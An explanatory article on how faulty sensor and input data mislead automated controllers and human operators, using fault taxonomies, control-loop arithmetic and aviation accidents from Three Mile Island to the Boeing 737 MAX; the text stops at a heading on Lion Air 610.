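# Faulty sensor and input data: how automated systems, AI and human operators cope

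## What faulty input data is and how it leads to a wrong decision

Faulty input data is a measurement, record or message that does not match what it should describe. The cause may be a worn sensor, a loose cable, a software bug, a typing error or a person who wants to mislead. Thermostats, autopilots, forecasting programs, nurses and pilots all sometimes act on such data because they rely mostly on readings and records rather than direct observation. A wrong reading can lead to a harmful action even when every later step works as designed.

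Engineers distinguish between errors, faults and failures. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, a glossary from the International Federation of Automatic Control, defines an error as a deviation between a measured or computed value and the correct one, and a fault as an unpermitted deviation of some property of the system from its usual condition. A failure is a permanent interruption of the system's ability to do its job. If a bent probe misreads by five degrees, the bend is the fault and the five degrees are the error. Input data can also be faulty when every device works properly, as when a patient's correct body weight is recorded in another patient's file.

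### From a physical quantity to an action

Hospitals often keep newborn babies warm with a heater controlled by a probe on the baby's skin. University of Michigan Health's *Temperature probe* explains that the heat increases when the skin reading is too low and decreases when it is too high. A sensor responds to skin temperature with an electrical change, which electronics convert into degrees. A cable or data link transmits the reading to the control unit, where a validity check may reject numbers that no living baby could produce. The unit uses the remaining readings to estimate whether the baby is too cold, too warm or about right. It then applies a rule to decide how to adjust the heat, and the heater carries out the decision.

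Now suppose a nurse leaves the probe under the heater while the bed preheats. GE HealthCare advises against this because the probe warms up and may read falsely high once it is on the baby. If it shows 37.5 °C when the skin is at 36 °C, the reading passes any reasonable validity check. The conversion, cable, check and rule all work correctly, but the system estimates that the baby is warm enough and turns down the heater when the baby needs more heat.

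Errors can also enter further along. *Sensor Faults*, by Sharma, Golubchik and Govindan, includes a case from a real deployment in which a lake chlorophyll sensor's readings rose to four or five times the actual concentration because of a problem in the analog-to-digital converter, which turns a voltage into a number. *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2017), a set of teaching slides on hazard analysis, marks the other entry points on a diagram of the control loop, including late feedback, missing feedback and wrong information from another controller.

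Human and software controllers both act on an estimate of the state of whatever they control. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, which draw on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, call this estimate a "process model". Accidents often occur when it is incorrect. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open while its indicator lamp was dark, and the operators concluded that the valve had closed. *Your lying virtual eyes*, a Surfing Complexity essay on software operations, recounts that the lamp showed only whether the valve's solenoid (the electromagnet that operates it) had power. The lamp was correct about the solenoid, and the error arose when the operators used it to estimate the valve's position.

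### The common types of fault

Most faulty values fall under one of nine descriptions.

| Fault | What happens to the value | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck value | It stays the same while the quantity changes | A fuel gauge that shows half full for the whole journey |
| Constant offset | It is wrong by the same amount every time | A bathroom scale that shows 2 kg with nobody on it |
| Drift | Its error grows slowly | A wall clock that loses a minute a week |
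| Spike | It jumps far from its neighbours for a moment | A fitness watch that shows a pulse of 190 while its wearer reads a book |
| Noise | It scatters more than usual | A kitchen scale whose last digits flicker under a resting bowl |
| Wrong scale | It is the true value times some factor | A speedometer set for smaller wheels, showing 90 km/h at a true 100 |
| Wrong unit | The number is right, but in another unit than the reader expects | A Fahrenheit recipe on a Celsius oven dial |
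| Stale value | It was right earlier, and the quantity has since moved | A departure board with the platform from ten minutes ago |
| Value attached to the wrong object | It is the right number for something else | A blood result in the file of another patient with the same surname |

The boundaries between fault types are not firm. *Tureis* (2026), a paper on sensors in smart homes, defines a spike as several consecutive readings with an unusually steep slope, while Sharma and colleagues use their equivalent term for a single bad sample. One fault can also turn into another. *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026), which simulates broken vibration sensors, notes that a constant offset may result from drift during earlier recordings.

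The newest scheme, in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026), sorts faults by their effect on a data stream into value faults (drift, a weakened signal, noise, spikes), timing faults (a stretched or compressed record) and availability faults (missing data and stuck sensors). A stuck sensor counts as an availability fault because a frozen reading removes information even though numbers keep arriving.

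Their eight test scenarios include neither a wrong unit nor a wrong object, understandably, because neither error requires a broken instrument. A scale that reports pounds and a program that expects kilograms can both work correctly, yet the program will use the wrong weight. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* bases a method of hazard analysis on the premise that unsafe interactions between components can cause accidents even when no component has failed. Unit errors like this have contributed to accidents, and testing each component alone would not have found them.

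### Loud faults, silent faults and falsification

A loud fault comes with an error message, a missing value or an alarm, while a silent fault produces a well-formed, plausible value that is wrong. *Tureis* similarly distinguishes "fail-stop" faults, which shut the sensor down, from "non-fail-stop" faults, which only generate incorrect data. A fail-stop fault can still be silent, because a sensor that has shut down may leave its last reading on the screen.

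How easy a fault is to notice often depends on the value and on who or what receives it. *Tureis* counts a sensor as stuck whether it freezes at a value inside or outside its expected range. A room thermometer stuck at −60 °C is obviously wrong, but one stuck at 21 °C may go unnoticed for a season. Software can also hide an obvious fault. Some data loggers write −999 where a reading is missing. If a program averages one such code with 999 readings of 20 °C, the result is 19.0 °C, a believable temperature with no trace of the missing reading.

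The share of faulty data varies widely between datasets. Sharma and colleagues searched four real datasets for spikes, noise and abnormal constant readings. Faults affected less than 0.01% of the samples in a six-month dataset and close to 20% in a three-month one. Faults began rarely, but one that went undetected for a while could spoil a large share of the record. These figures exclude calibration faults (wrong offset, wrong scale and drift), which are harder to see, so the true share of wrong values may well be higher.

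Deliberate falsification can produce exactly the same numbers as an accidental fault. *A Taxonomy of Sensor Network Anomalies and Their Detection Approaches* notes that an attacker who takes over a sensor can inject false readings into the network, and a false 21 °C looks like any other 21 °C. The difference is that an attacker picks the error that will do the most damage. Adams, DeCollo and colleagues point out in *The Impact of Sensor Faults on Condition Monitoring of a Hydraulic Actuator* that a test method that searches for the most harmful corruption may choose one that could never occur on a real machine. Good results against accidental faults are therefore weak evidence of how a system will handle attacks, and it is also doubtful that good results against attacks show how it will handle accidental faults.

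Comparing a sensor with its neighbours works better when their faults are independent. Sharma and colleagues found no correlation in space or time among the faults in their data. But an attacker can corrupt all the neighbours alike, and so can a common-mode fault. This is a single cause, such as ice or a shared power supply, that affects several supposedly independent sensors in the same way.

### One error in a feedback loop and in a single calculation

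Many sensors follow something close to a straight line. If x is the true value and y the reading, then

y = a·x + b

where a is the gain (the scale factor) and b the offset. A perfect sensor has a = 1 and b = 0. *Self-Calibration Methods for Uncontrolled Environments in Sensor Networks* (2019), a survey of how to correct sensors in the field, uses the same form and defines drift as a change in gain and offset over time.

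A feedback controller compares the reading y with a target r and keeps adjusting its output until the two agree. At rest, therefore, y = r. Putting the sensor equation in place of y gives a·x + b = r, and so

x = (r − b)/a

The controller adjusts the system until the sensor reading matches the target, so if the reading is wrong, the true value is off target by the size of the error.

For example, a tank of oil might have a target temperature of 100 °C and a sensor that reads half the true temperature, so that a = 0.5 and b = 0. When the oil reaches 100 °C, the display shows 50 and the heater stays on. The display doesn't show 100 until the oil reaches 200 °C. The system settles there, with the display matching the target but the oil 100 degrees too hot.

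Other faults make the oil settle at other temperatures. A sensor that reads 5 degrees low (a = 1, b = −5) holds the oil at 105 °C. The calibration survey cites a data sheet that lists a maximum gain drift of 5% a year for electrochemical sensors. If a temperature sensor lost 5% of its gain, the oil would settle at 100/0.95, or about 105.3 °C. If the sensor sends Fahrenheit readings to a controller that works in Celsius (a = 1.8, b = 32), the oil never gets hotter than 37.8 °C.

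A stuck sensor is worse, because a = 0 and the equation has no solution. If the reading freezes below the target, the heater runs until it reaches the limit of its power or a safety cut-out trips, and if it freezes above the target, the heater stays off. The formula also holds only if the heater is strong enough to reach the resting point and the controller removes the whole difference. Simpler controllers, whose output is only proportional to the difference, settle somewhat short of that point.

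The same error behaves differently in a single calculation. Suppose a technician reads the faulty thermometer once, when the oil is at 100 °C, and enters 50 in a report. The error stays at 50 degrees because the entry doesn't cause the oil to be heated further. A colleague who knows the tank may also notice the odd number and question it, whereas the feedback loop removes that clue by bringing the display to the expected value. A single wrong calculation is not always milder, since a drug dose based on half the patient's weight can do harm without any feedback.

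Windmann and colleagues measured errors of this one-off sort in forecasting models, programs that predict the next hours of a quantity such as air pollution or wind-turbine power from past readings. They corrupted the past readings but not the future value to be predicted, and compared each model's error with and without the corruption. The score excluded feedback effects. Low error on clean data was a poor guide to behaviour under faults, because models that had it could still degrade sharply. Chronos-2, a large pretrained model used without further training, had the largest worst-case degradation on two of the four datasets. The faults were synthetic and came one at a time, so the models' ranking may not carry over to a particular plant.

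### Noticing, explaining and recovering

Detection means noticing that something is wrong, diagnosis means working out what it is, and recovery means getting back to a safe state. IFAC divides diagnosis into isolation (finding the kind and location of a fault) and identification (finding its size and its behaviour over time).

Each ability can fail without the others. A worker who smells scorched oil beside the tank has detected a problem. If she blames the heater and replaces it, her diagnosis is wrong, and the new heater will take the oil back to 200 °C. If she correctly blames the thermometer but has no spare, she can make the tank safe by cutting the power, but she cannot keep running it at 100 °C. Cutting the power also works without a diagnosis, which is why shutdown is such a common response in plants that can safely stop. An aircraft in flight does not have that option. The operators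 at Three Mile Island needed several hours to reach the correct diagnosis, and they were making decisions the whole time.

Fault detection can miss a real fault or raise a false alarm when there is none. Sharma and colleagues tested simple detection rules. One flags a reading if it differs from the previous one by more than a set threshold. Lowering the threshold catches smaller jumps but also flags more genuine changes in the weather. Another rule computes the standard deviation, a measure of scatter, over a window of readings and flags noise if it is too high or a stuck sensor if it is zero. All the methods they tried on real datasets produced misses and false alarms, and they proposed combining methods to reduce whichever error matters more in a given use.

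When faults are rare, even an accurate check can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a check catches 99% of faulty readings and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. If 0.01% of a million readings are faulty, it catches 99 of the 100 faulty readings but also flags 9,999 good ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. If 20% of the readings were faulty, about 96% of the alarms would be real.

A check can also miss a fault that doesn't change the quantity it measures. Adams and colleagues derive that a constant offset shifts a signal's average by the same amount but leaves its variance (the square of the standard deviation) unchanged, while added noise raises the variance but leaves the expected average unchanged. A check on variance alone will therefore miss every constant offset, however large. They found the same pattern when they trained programs to judge the condition of a hydraulic machine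 from 17 sensors, some with artificial faults in the training data. Programs that used only averages lost little accuracy until more than ten sensors were noisy, provided noise was added to the least important sensors first, but they lost accuracy quickly once several sensors had an offset.

A person or program can check a reading against other measurements or against knowledge of what is plausible. Other measurements might come from a second thermometer in the tank, a neighbouring weather station or a nurse's hand on the baby's skin. Automatic systems vote among redundant sensors or use analytical redundancy, which compares a sensor's reading with a value calculated from other sensors. Knowledge of what is plausible includes the physical limits of a quantity, how fast it can change and how it behaved yesterday. Other measurements do not help if a common cause has corrupted them all, and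 knowledge of what is plausible can lead a checker to reject a correct reading when something extraordinary happens.

An outdoor thermometer with a constant offset still shows the normal rise and fall of temperature between day and night. Sharma and colleagues call the detection of such calibration faults an open problem when there is neither a trusted reference value nor a model of what the sensor should show. The fault in the oil tank is easier to detect because a second thermometer would read 200 °C. Even without one, an operator could check the electricity meter. If the tank loses heat in proportion to the temperature difference between it and a 20 °C room, holding it at 200 °C takes 2.25 times as much power as holding it at 100 °C.

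## How automatic control systems check their sensors, and how the checks fail

Automatic controllers check their sensors many times a second, usually with several kinds of check together. The flight computers of the Airbus A330 are a good example because investigators published their rules in unusual detail after an accident in 2008. *In-flight upset* (2011), by the ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, explains how the computers handled the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift, so the computers lower the nose when the measured angle passes a limit. A false high reading can therefore send an aircraft into a descent when nothing else is wrong with it.

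### Range and rate limits

A range limit rejects any value that the quantity could not plausibly have. The A330's computers accepted angles of attack from −10 to +30 degrees. If the value fell outside that range, they switched to a simpler control mode without automatic stall protection. The range has to be wide enough to include values reached in emergencies, so it can let large errors through. An airliner cruises at an angle of two or three degrees, so a reading could be more than 20 degrees too high and still pass.

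A rate limit restricts how fast a value may change. Suppose the oil in a tank cannot warm by more than 2 °C a minute. If the thermometer jumps from 100 to 120 °C for one second, a rate-limited controller raises the value it uses by only about 0.03 °C in that second. But if the thermometer drifts upward by 0.1 °C a minute, every change is within the limit, and the controller accepts a reading that is 6 °C wrong after an hour. If a false value gets through, the limit also slows the return to the true one.

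### Median voting and common-mode faults

A controller with three sensors can use the median, or middle value, of their readings. If they read 5, 5 and 30 degrees, the mean is 13.3 but the median is 5, and it would still be 5 if the third sensor read 3,000. With two sensors, a controller can detect a disagreement but cannot identify which sensor is wrong. With only one, as in the 737 MAX's automatic trim system, it has no other reading to compare.

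The A330's computers used the median for most flight data. If a value from one sensor unit stayed too far from the median for too long, the computers stopped using the relevant part of that unit for the rest of the flight and did not warn the crew.

Voting works only while most of the sensors are right. If two of three sensors stick at 4 degrees while the true value is 18, the median is 4. The healthy sensor is 14 degrees from the median, so the controller rejects it.

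The chance that two of three sensors fail together depends almost entirely on whether the sensors fail independently. Suppose each sensor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing silently on a given flight. If they fail independently, the chance that two or more fail is about 3 in 100 million. Now add a 1 in 100,000 chance of a common-mode fault that disables two at once. The total risk rises more than 300-fold, and nearly all of it comes from that fault. A fourth sensor of the same type in the same place would do little to reduce it. Ice crystals blocked the speed probes of Air France 447 together in 2009, and both guidance computers of the Ariane 501 rocket shut down because of the same software error.

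Working sensors can also give the same wrong value. The A330 has one angle-of-attack sensor on the left of the fuselage and two close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways, the two on the right can err in the same way and outvote the left one, even if it is closest to the truth. Airbus therefore used the average of sensor 1 (left) and sensor 2 (right) for angle of attack alone, and kept the median for checking.

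### Comparing a sensor with a prediction

Analytical redundancy can detect some common-mode faults because it compares a sensor with other kinds of sensor. In still air with the wings level, the angle of attack is roughly the angle of the nose above the horizon minus the climb angle. If the nose is 5 degrees up and the aircraft climbs at 2 degrees, the angle of attack should be about 3 degrees. A sensor that reads 30 differs from the calculated value by 27 degrees, even if the sensor next to it also reads 30.

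The calculation needs a tolerance because the formula is only a model. At 450 knots, a vertical gust of 20 knots changes the angle of attack by about 2.5 degrees before the nose moves. If engineers set the tolerance below 2.5 degrees, the check raises false alarms in rough air. Any error in the nose and climb angles also affects the calculated value.

Other controllers compare each new reading with a prediction based on the earlier ones. The usual tool is the Kalman filter, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of a quantity, corrects it a little with each reading and tracks how uncertain it is. The filter rejects a reading if

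νᵀS⁻¹ν > threshold

Here ν is the list of differences between the new readings and the predicted ones. S is a table of how much those differences normally vary, individually and together, given sensor noise and uncertainty in the prediction. The result measures how large the differences are relative to their normal size. With one sensor, it reduces to ν²/S, the squared difference divided by its usual variance.

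Suppose the filter predicts 100 °C and the differences between readings and predictions have a standard deviation of 2 degrees, so their variance S is 4. With a threshold of 9, the filter rejects any reading more than 6 degrees from the prediction. A reading of 120 °C scores 20²/4 = 100, so the filter rejects it.

With two thermometers in the tank, the test can catch a disagreement that neither reading would reveal alone. The two readings usually differ from the prediction in the same direction, because much of the difference comes from error in the prediction itself. Suppose each difference has a variance of 4 and their covariance (the measure of how they move together) is 3.6. If both thermometers read 3 degrees above the prediction, the score is about 2.4 and they pass. If one reads 3 degrees above and the other 3 degrees below, the score is 45, although each reading tested alone would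 score only 2.25.

A slow drift passes this test because the prediction follows the sensor. After each accepted reading, the filter moves its estimate towards that reading by a fraction K of the difference. Suppose the oil stays at 100 °C while its only thermometer drifts upward by d degrees per reading. Ignoring noise, the next difference is what remained of the last one plus the new drift:

ν(next) = (1 − K)·ν + d

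The difference stops growing when ν = d/K. If K = 0.2 and d = 0.1, the difference settles at 0.5 degrees, and the score is 0.25/4, or about 0.06. After 200 readings the thermometer shows 120 °C, the filter predicts 119.5 °C, and every reading has passed. The filter would have rejected the same 20-degree error if it had arrived in one jump. With these settings, any drift slower than 1.2 degrees per reading passes the check.

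The filter also rejects a correct reading if someone pumps hot oil into the tank and the temperature really jumps by 20 degrees. Designers therefore have to decide how long a controller should keep rejecting a reading before it accepts the new value or permanently stops using the sensor. The A330's designers chose times of about a second.

### What the checks handle better than a person

The A330's computers compared the three angle-of-attack values every 40 milliseconds. If sensor 1 or 2 moved too far from the median, the computers stopped using both sensors and kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If the deviation lasted more than 1 second, they rejected the unit that supplied the deviating value, and after the 1.2 seconds they used the average of the two remaining sensors.

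The ATSB worked through several faults under these rules. Neither a large, lasting jump in one sensor nor a single short spike affected the value used for control. A value that moved steadily away from the correct one had a brief, minor effect until it crossed the threshold, and then none. A lasting jump too small to reach the threshold had a constant but very minor effect.

For a sudden fault in one sensor out of three, automatic checks are plainly better than a person. A spike of a few tenths of a second is over before a pilot can read the number, let alone compare it with two others, and nobody could repeat that comparison 25 times a second for a whole flight.

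Their record in service is also good. According to the ATSB's online summary of *In-flight upset* (2011), the A330 and the related A340 had flown more than 28 million hours with only one known case in which this design let bad angle-of-attack data push the nose down. This count excludes any wrong values that got through without visibly moving an aircraft.

### Qantas 72 and the 1.2-second memory

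On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of the A330's three air data inertial reference units began to send out false spikes in its data. These units supply the flight computers with speed, altitude, attitude and angle of attack. The autopilot disconnected and the crew received a stream of warnings, most of them spurious. Two minutes after the first spikes the aircraft suddenly pitched down, and it did so again less than three minutes later. The first time, the nose dropped to about 8.4 degrees below the horizon and the aircraft lost 650 feet. Almost everyone not wearing a seat belt hit the ceiling. The ATSB counted at least 119 people injured, 12 seriously.

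The check that held the last good value in memory for 1.2 seconds failed. When that time was up, the computers accepted the next average of sensors 1 and 2 without applying a rate limit or comparing it with the third sensor. This was safe if the first spike had ended, and if it had lasted more than a second, the computers would already have stopped using the unit. But if a second spike was present exactly 1.2 seconds after the first began, the computers used it in the control calculation.

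Airbus reproduced the first pitch-down in simulation with a faulty sensor value of 50.6 degrees and a healthy one of 2.3. The computers applied their 30-degree limit to the average of the two, which was about 26, so the limit did not block the faulty value. A 30-degree limit on each sensor would have caught this spike, but not the 16.9-degree value that Airbus needed to reproduce the second pitch-down.

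Two protections responded to the false value of 26 degrees, one against stalling and one against a tendency to pitch up at high speed. Together they moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 10 degrees. The simulated spike lasted only about 0.4 seconds beyond the end of the memory period. The rate limit, which normally keeps false jumps out, then brought the value down slowly, so the protections stayed active for about 1.8 seconds in all, during which the pilots' control sticks had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

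The aircraft had three primary flight computers, each with two channels that checked each other. Different teams had programmed the two channels from the same specification. This guards against a coding mistake by one team, but a gap in the specification can end up in both programs. The two channels sampled the data at slightly different moments, and after the first pitch-down this difference triggered a fault message. The first computer lost control of the elevators. Another took over, ran the same algorithm on data from the same faulty unit, and commanded the second pitch-down.

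The simulation of the first event closely matched the recorded elevator movement. The account of the second event is more of a reconstruction, because it requires at least four spikes and a change of control mode at the right moment.

Many of the spikes occurred because the unit's processor had combined the value of one quantity with the label of another. The altitude of 37,012 feet, for example, becomes an angle of attack of 50.625 degrees when it is labelled as one. The unit's self-tests did not check for this error, so the unit sent out the false air data as valid. The ATSB judged a software bug, a hardware fault and electromagnetic interference to be unlikely triggers. It did not have enough evidence to decide whether a high-energy particle had struck a chip.

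Airbus rewrote the algorithm without the 1.2-second memory. The ATSB recorded in *Safety issue* that the new version still averaged sensors 1 and 2. All of Qantas's A330s had an interim version by November 2009.

### Malaysia Airlines 124 and the return of a failed sensor

Ignoring a faulty sensor only helps if the system keeps ignoring it. On 1 August 2005, Malaysia Airlines Flight 124, a Boeing 777, was climbing out of Perth when its nose rose abruptly. The aircraft climbed to about 41,000 feet and lost so much speed that the stall warning went off. The crew disconnected the autopilot, regained control and returned to Perth, and nobody was hurt.

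Australian investigators traced the event to the unit that measured the aircraft's motion. It had six accelerometers, more than it needed, so that it could keep working if one failed. One did fail in 2001, and the unit excluded it and stayed in service for another four years. When a second accelerometer failed on the 2005 flight, the unit excluded that one too, but a software error let it use the first one again. The unit then sent false accelerations to the flight computers.

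The unit had detected both faults correctly but failed to recover from them. The spare accelerometer also made the software error harder to find, because the error could do no harm until a second accelerometer failed.

### XL Airways 888T and the outvoted sensor

When Airbus designed the A330 and A340, it recognised that two angle-of-attack sensors with the same error would outvote a correct one. According to the ATSB, Airbus considered it "extremely improbable" that two of the units involved would fail at the same time. Seven weeks after Qantas 72, two sensors failed together on an Airbus A320 with similar voting logic.

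XL Airways Germany was about to return the aircraft to its owner, Air New Zealand, after maintenance and repainting at Perpignan in France. Three days before a test flight on 27 November 2008, workers rinsed the fuselage with water without first covering the angle-of-attack sensors, although Airbus's manual required it. Water got into the sensors and froze during the flight, and two of the three sensors stuck at nearly the same value.

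A frozen sensor is hard to notice in steady cruise because the true angle of attack hardly changes. As the aircraft slowed, the angle rose, but only the healthy sensor measured the change. The computers compared the three sensors' values and rejected the healthy sensor's value.

The crew then tried an improvised test of the low-speed protection. They began at roughly 3,000 feet, although the procedure called for about 14,000. They expected the computers to intervene before a stall, but the computers were using data from two frozen sensors. The aircraft stalled, and the crew could not recover before it hit the sea. All seven people on board died. French investigators attributed the accident to the combination of the blocked sensors and the decision to test at such a low altitude.

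Comparing the angle-of-attack readings with the airspeed could have exposed the frozen sensors. The speed fell from 136 to 99 knots in 35 seconds. At the same angle of attack and flap setting, a wing produces only about 53% as much lift at 99 knots as at 136, because lift varies with the square of the speed. An aircraft in level flight with its flaps unchanged must therefore increase its angle of attack as it slows. A steady angle reading was inconsistent with the fall in speed, regardless of the result of the sensor vote.

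### The JetBlue event of 2025 and the A320 modification

On 30 October 2025, an A320 flying as JetBlue 1230 from Cancún to Newark pitched down at 35,000 feet in smooth, clear air and lost about 100 feet. Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. These details come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) preliminary text, which appears in *October 30, 2025 · Airbus A320-232 · N605JB* (2025) on NTSB Reports, an independent archive.

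The A320 has two elevator and aileron computers, or ELACs, which control its pitch and roll. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes JetBlue's fault report, which identified the second ELAC as the cause and noted that the autopilot stayed on. A notice from the French investigators, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, reports that the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and that it probably happened as control switched from one ELAC to the other.

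Airbus alerted airlines on 28 November. Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) attributes the event to a vulnerability to solar flares in one type of ELAC when it ran software version L104. Earlier versions did not have the problem. Airbus warned that, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could overload the aircraft's structure. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency directive the same day requiring airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight.

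The flight control problem potentially affected about 6,000 A320 aircraft, and by 1 December fewer than 100 still needed the fix. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* describes the fix as reverting to earlier software on newer aircraft and changing hardware on older ones. EASA attributed the problem to a software update, according to Castanet's *Airlines work to fix software glitch on A320 aircraft*.

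Several scientists doubted that the Sun was responsible. University of Surrey researchers quoted in Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* (2025) called the explanation "somewhat puzzling" because radiation at the aircraft's altitude had been normal that day. Matthew Owens, a space physicist at the University of Reading, pointed instead to cosmic rays, particles from outside the solar system that arrive constantly and can also flip a bit in a chip from 0 to 1 or back. *Single Event Upset*, by the Belgian solar-physics centre SIDC, also calls a cosmic ray the most plausible cause, since no burst of solar protons was under way in late October. The large solar storm that autumn came on 11 November, 12 days after the flight.

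The case for a particle strike of any kind rests largely on elimination. According to SIDC, Airbus tested many scenarios on a simulator with real aircraft components and ruled out every one except a particle strike. This method is reasonable, but it works only if the list of scenarios includes the true cause, and SIDC does not give the list. Qantas 72 is not much help as a precedent either, because the ATSB left open whether a particle strike was involved. SIDC incorrectly writes that the ATSB considered one extremely unlikely in that case.

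The remedy is also puzzling, since changing software doesn't stop particles from hitting a chip. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, the system-safety specialist Peter Ladkin (2025) suggested two possibilities. The hardware of the two versions might differ, or L104 might contain a new rule that moves the elevators in a certain condition, which a flipped bit might falsely indicate. Owens likewise presumed that the older software kept the resulting glitch from becoming serious.

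A rough calculation suggests that bit flips are common even at normal radiation levels. SIDC cites an estimate of about 60 memory errors per hour per gigabyte at the peak of the November storm, when radiation at flight altitude was nearly ten times its normal level. If errors rise in proportion to radiation, one megabyte of unprotected memory would have an error about every 170 flight hours on an ordinary day, and a fleet of thousands of aircraft would have many errors a day. The main question would then be why the computer didn't contain the flipped bit.

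If a bit did flip inside the ELAC, checks on the sensors could not have caught it, because a number can change later in the calculation even when all the sensors are right and agree. Only comparing the computers' outputs would reveal the error. The A320 does this, but either the comparisons took effect too late to prevent the pitch-down or the switch between computers contributed to it. The published findings do not show which.

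Later documents from the authorities are more cautious than Airbus's alert. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency directive in July 2026, describes an ELAC malfunction as a "possible contributing factor". The NTSB's text refers to a concern about the design of the ELAC software. Neither document mentions radiation, but neither body has rejected the particle explanation. The NTSB's investigation was still open in late August 2026, and the Board had not named a cause.

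## Automation that acts on one wrong sensor

When an automated function relies on a single sensor, the harm from a wrong but plausible value depends on how far the function can move the controls and how soon the crew stops it. Two such functions on Boeing 737s contributed to three fatal accidents, one in 2009 and two less than five months apart in 2018 and 2019.

### Turkish Airlines 1951 and the closed throttles

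On 25 February 2009, a Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul was approaching Amsterdam on autopilot. It had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground from a radio echo. At about 1,950 feet, the left altimeter jumped to −8 feet and did not mark the value as invalid. The autothrottle, which sets engine power, took its height from that altimeter alone, so it switched to the mode used just before touchdown and closed the throttles. The autopilot used the right altimeter, which was working, so it kept following the approach path and raised the nose as the aircraft slowed.

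Three pilots were in the cockpit because the first officer was still in training and the airline had assigned a safety pilot to watch the flight. They did not notice the loss of speed for about 100 seconds. They had joined the approach path from above, where low power is normal, so the closed throttles looked right at first. The stall warning went off at about 460 feet. The first officer pushed the throttles forward, but the autothrottle was still on and closed them again. The aircraft stalled and hit a field about 1.5 km short of the runway, killing nine of the 135 people on board.

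A simple check for impossible changes in height would have caught this fault, since no aircraft can lose nearly 2,000 feet in an instant. The right-hand altimeter also gave the correct height throughout.

### How MCAS worked as first certified

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a set of safety recommendations from September 2019, explains that the engines and their housings pushed the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots also move the stabiliser, usually with a thumb switch, so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. They call this trimming.

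KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), from Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes how the original version worked:

1. The aircraft had one angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose and two flight control computers, each of which used the sensor on its own side. Only one computer ran MCAS on a given flight. This was the left one after power-up, and the two then took turns.
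2. MCAS became active when the autopilot was off, the flaps (the panels that extend from the wing for take-off and landing) were fully retracted, and the measured angle exceeded a threshold that depended on speed.
3. It then moved the stabiliser nose-down, by an amount that depended on the angle and the speed.
4. If the measured angle fell below a reset threshold, it moved the stabiliser back.
5. A pilot could stop it at any time with the thumb switch. But if the measured angle was still high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down again.

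A single MCAS activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds. The limit in an earlier design was 0.6 degrees, but Boeing raised it when it extended MCAS to lower speeds.

The function repeated because each correction by the pilot also reset it. If s is the stabiliser's position, m the movement by MCAS and p the pilot's correction, then after one cycle

s(next) = s − m + p

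A pilot who fully reverses each automatic nose-down movement of the stabiliser can hold the aircraft steady indefinitely, and according to KNKT, the design assumed that crews would always do this. If the pilot reverses only half of each 2.5-degree movement, the stabiliser ends every cycle 1.25 degrees closer to its nose-down stop. Lion Air 610 taxied out with its stabiliser 6.6 degrees from that stop, so at that rate the stabiliser would have reached it on the fifth activation.

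Boeing also removed a safeguard. On earlier 737s, pulling the control column back, the most natural reaction to a falling nose, interrupts any nose-down movement of the stabiliser. MCAS had to lower the nose while the pilot was pulling, so Boeing disabled this interruption whenever MCAS was active.

The Boeing 737 MAX compared its two angle-of-attack sensors, but only to trigger a message to the pilots. The message, AOA DISAGREE, was meant to appear if the sensors differed by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds. Because of a software mistake, it worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display. About 20% of airlines had bought the display, but Lion Air was not one of them. Boeing found the mistake in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety and scheduled the correction for 2020.

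### A repair that made the fault silent

The Lion Air aircraft first had an obvious fault. On 26 October 2018, warning flags replaced the speed and altitude on the captain's display. Engineers reset and tested the system several times over two days, but the flags returned. On 28 October, an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor. A later examination of the removed sensor found an intermittent break in its wiring.

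The replacement read about 21 degrees too high. KNKT concluded that a repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated it the year before. The engineer in Denpasar lacked the recommended test equipment. The approved alternative was to move the sensor's vane to its top, middle and bottom positions and check the values on a computer, but he did not record the values. The photographs he gave investigators of the test turned out to show a different aircraft. The built-in electronic test reported no faults.

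### The flight before Lion Air 610

That evening the aircraft flew from Denpasar to Jakarta. The captain's stick shaker, a motor that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, ran from liftoff until landing. The aircraft's computers also use the angle of attack to correct speed and altitude, so the captain's readings of both were too low. Messages showed that these readings disagreed with the first officer's, but none of the warnings indicated which sensor was at fault.

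The captain compared both displays with the standby instruments, concluded that his own was wrong and gave control to the first officer. After the flaps came up, MCAS lowered the nose several times and the crew trimmed it back. They noticed that the aircraft was trimming by itself, and the captain used the cut-out switches, which disconnect the electric trim motor. According to the NTSB, he then switched the motor back on, the problem returned almost at once, and he cut the motor off again. This showed that the electric trim was the problem. The crew turned the trim wheel by hand for the rest of the flight and landed in Jakarta.

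The crew recovered without fully diagnosing the fault. The captain reported the speed and altitude disagreements and a warning light for the control feel system in the technical log, but left out the stick shaker and the use of the cut-out switches. Engineers in Jakarta flushed the air pressure lines and cleaned an electrical connector. After their tests passed, they released the aircraft with the same sensor in place.

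### Lion Air 610

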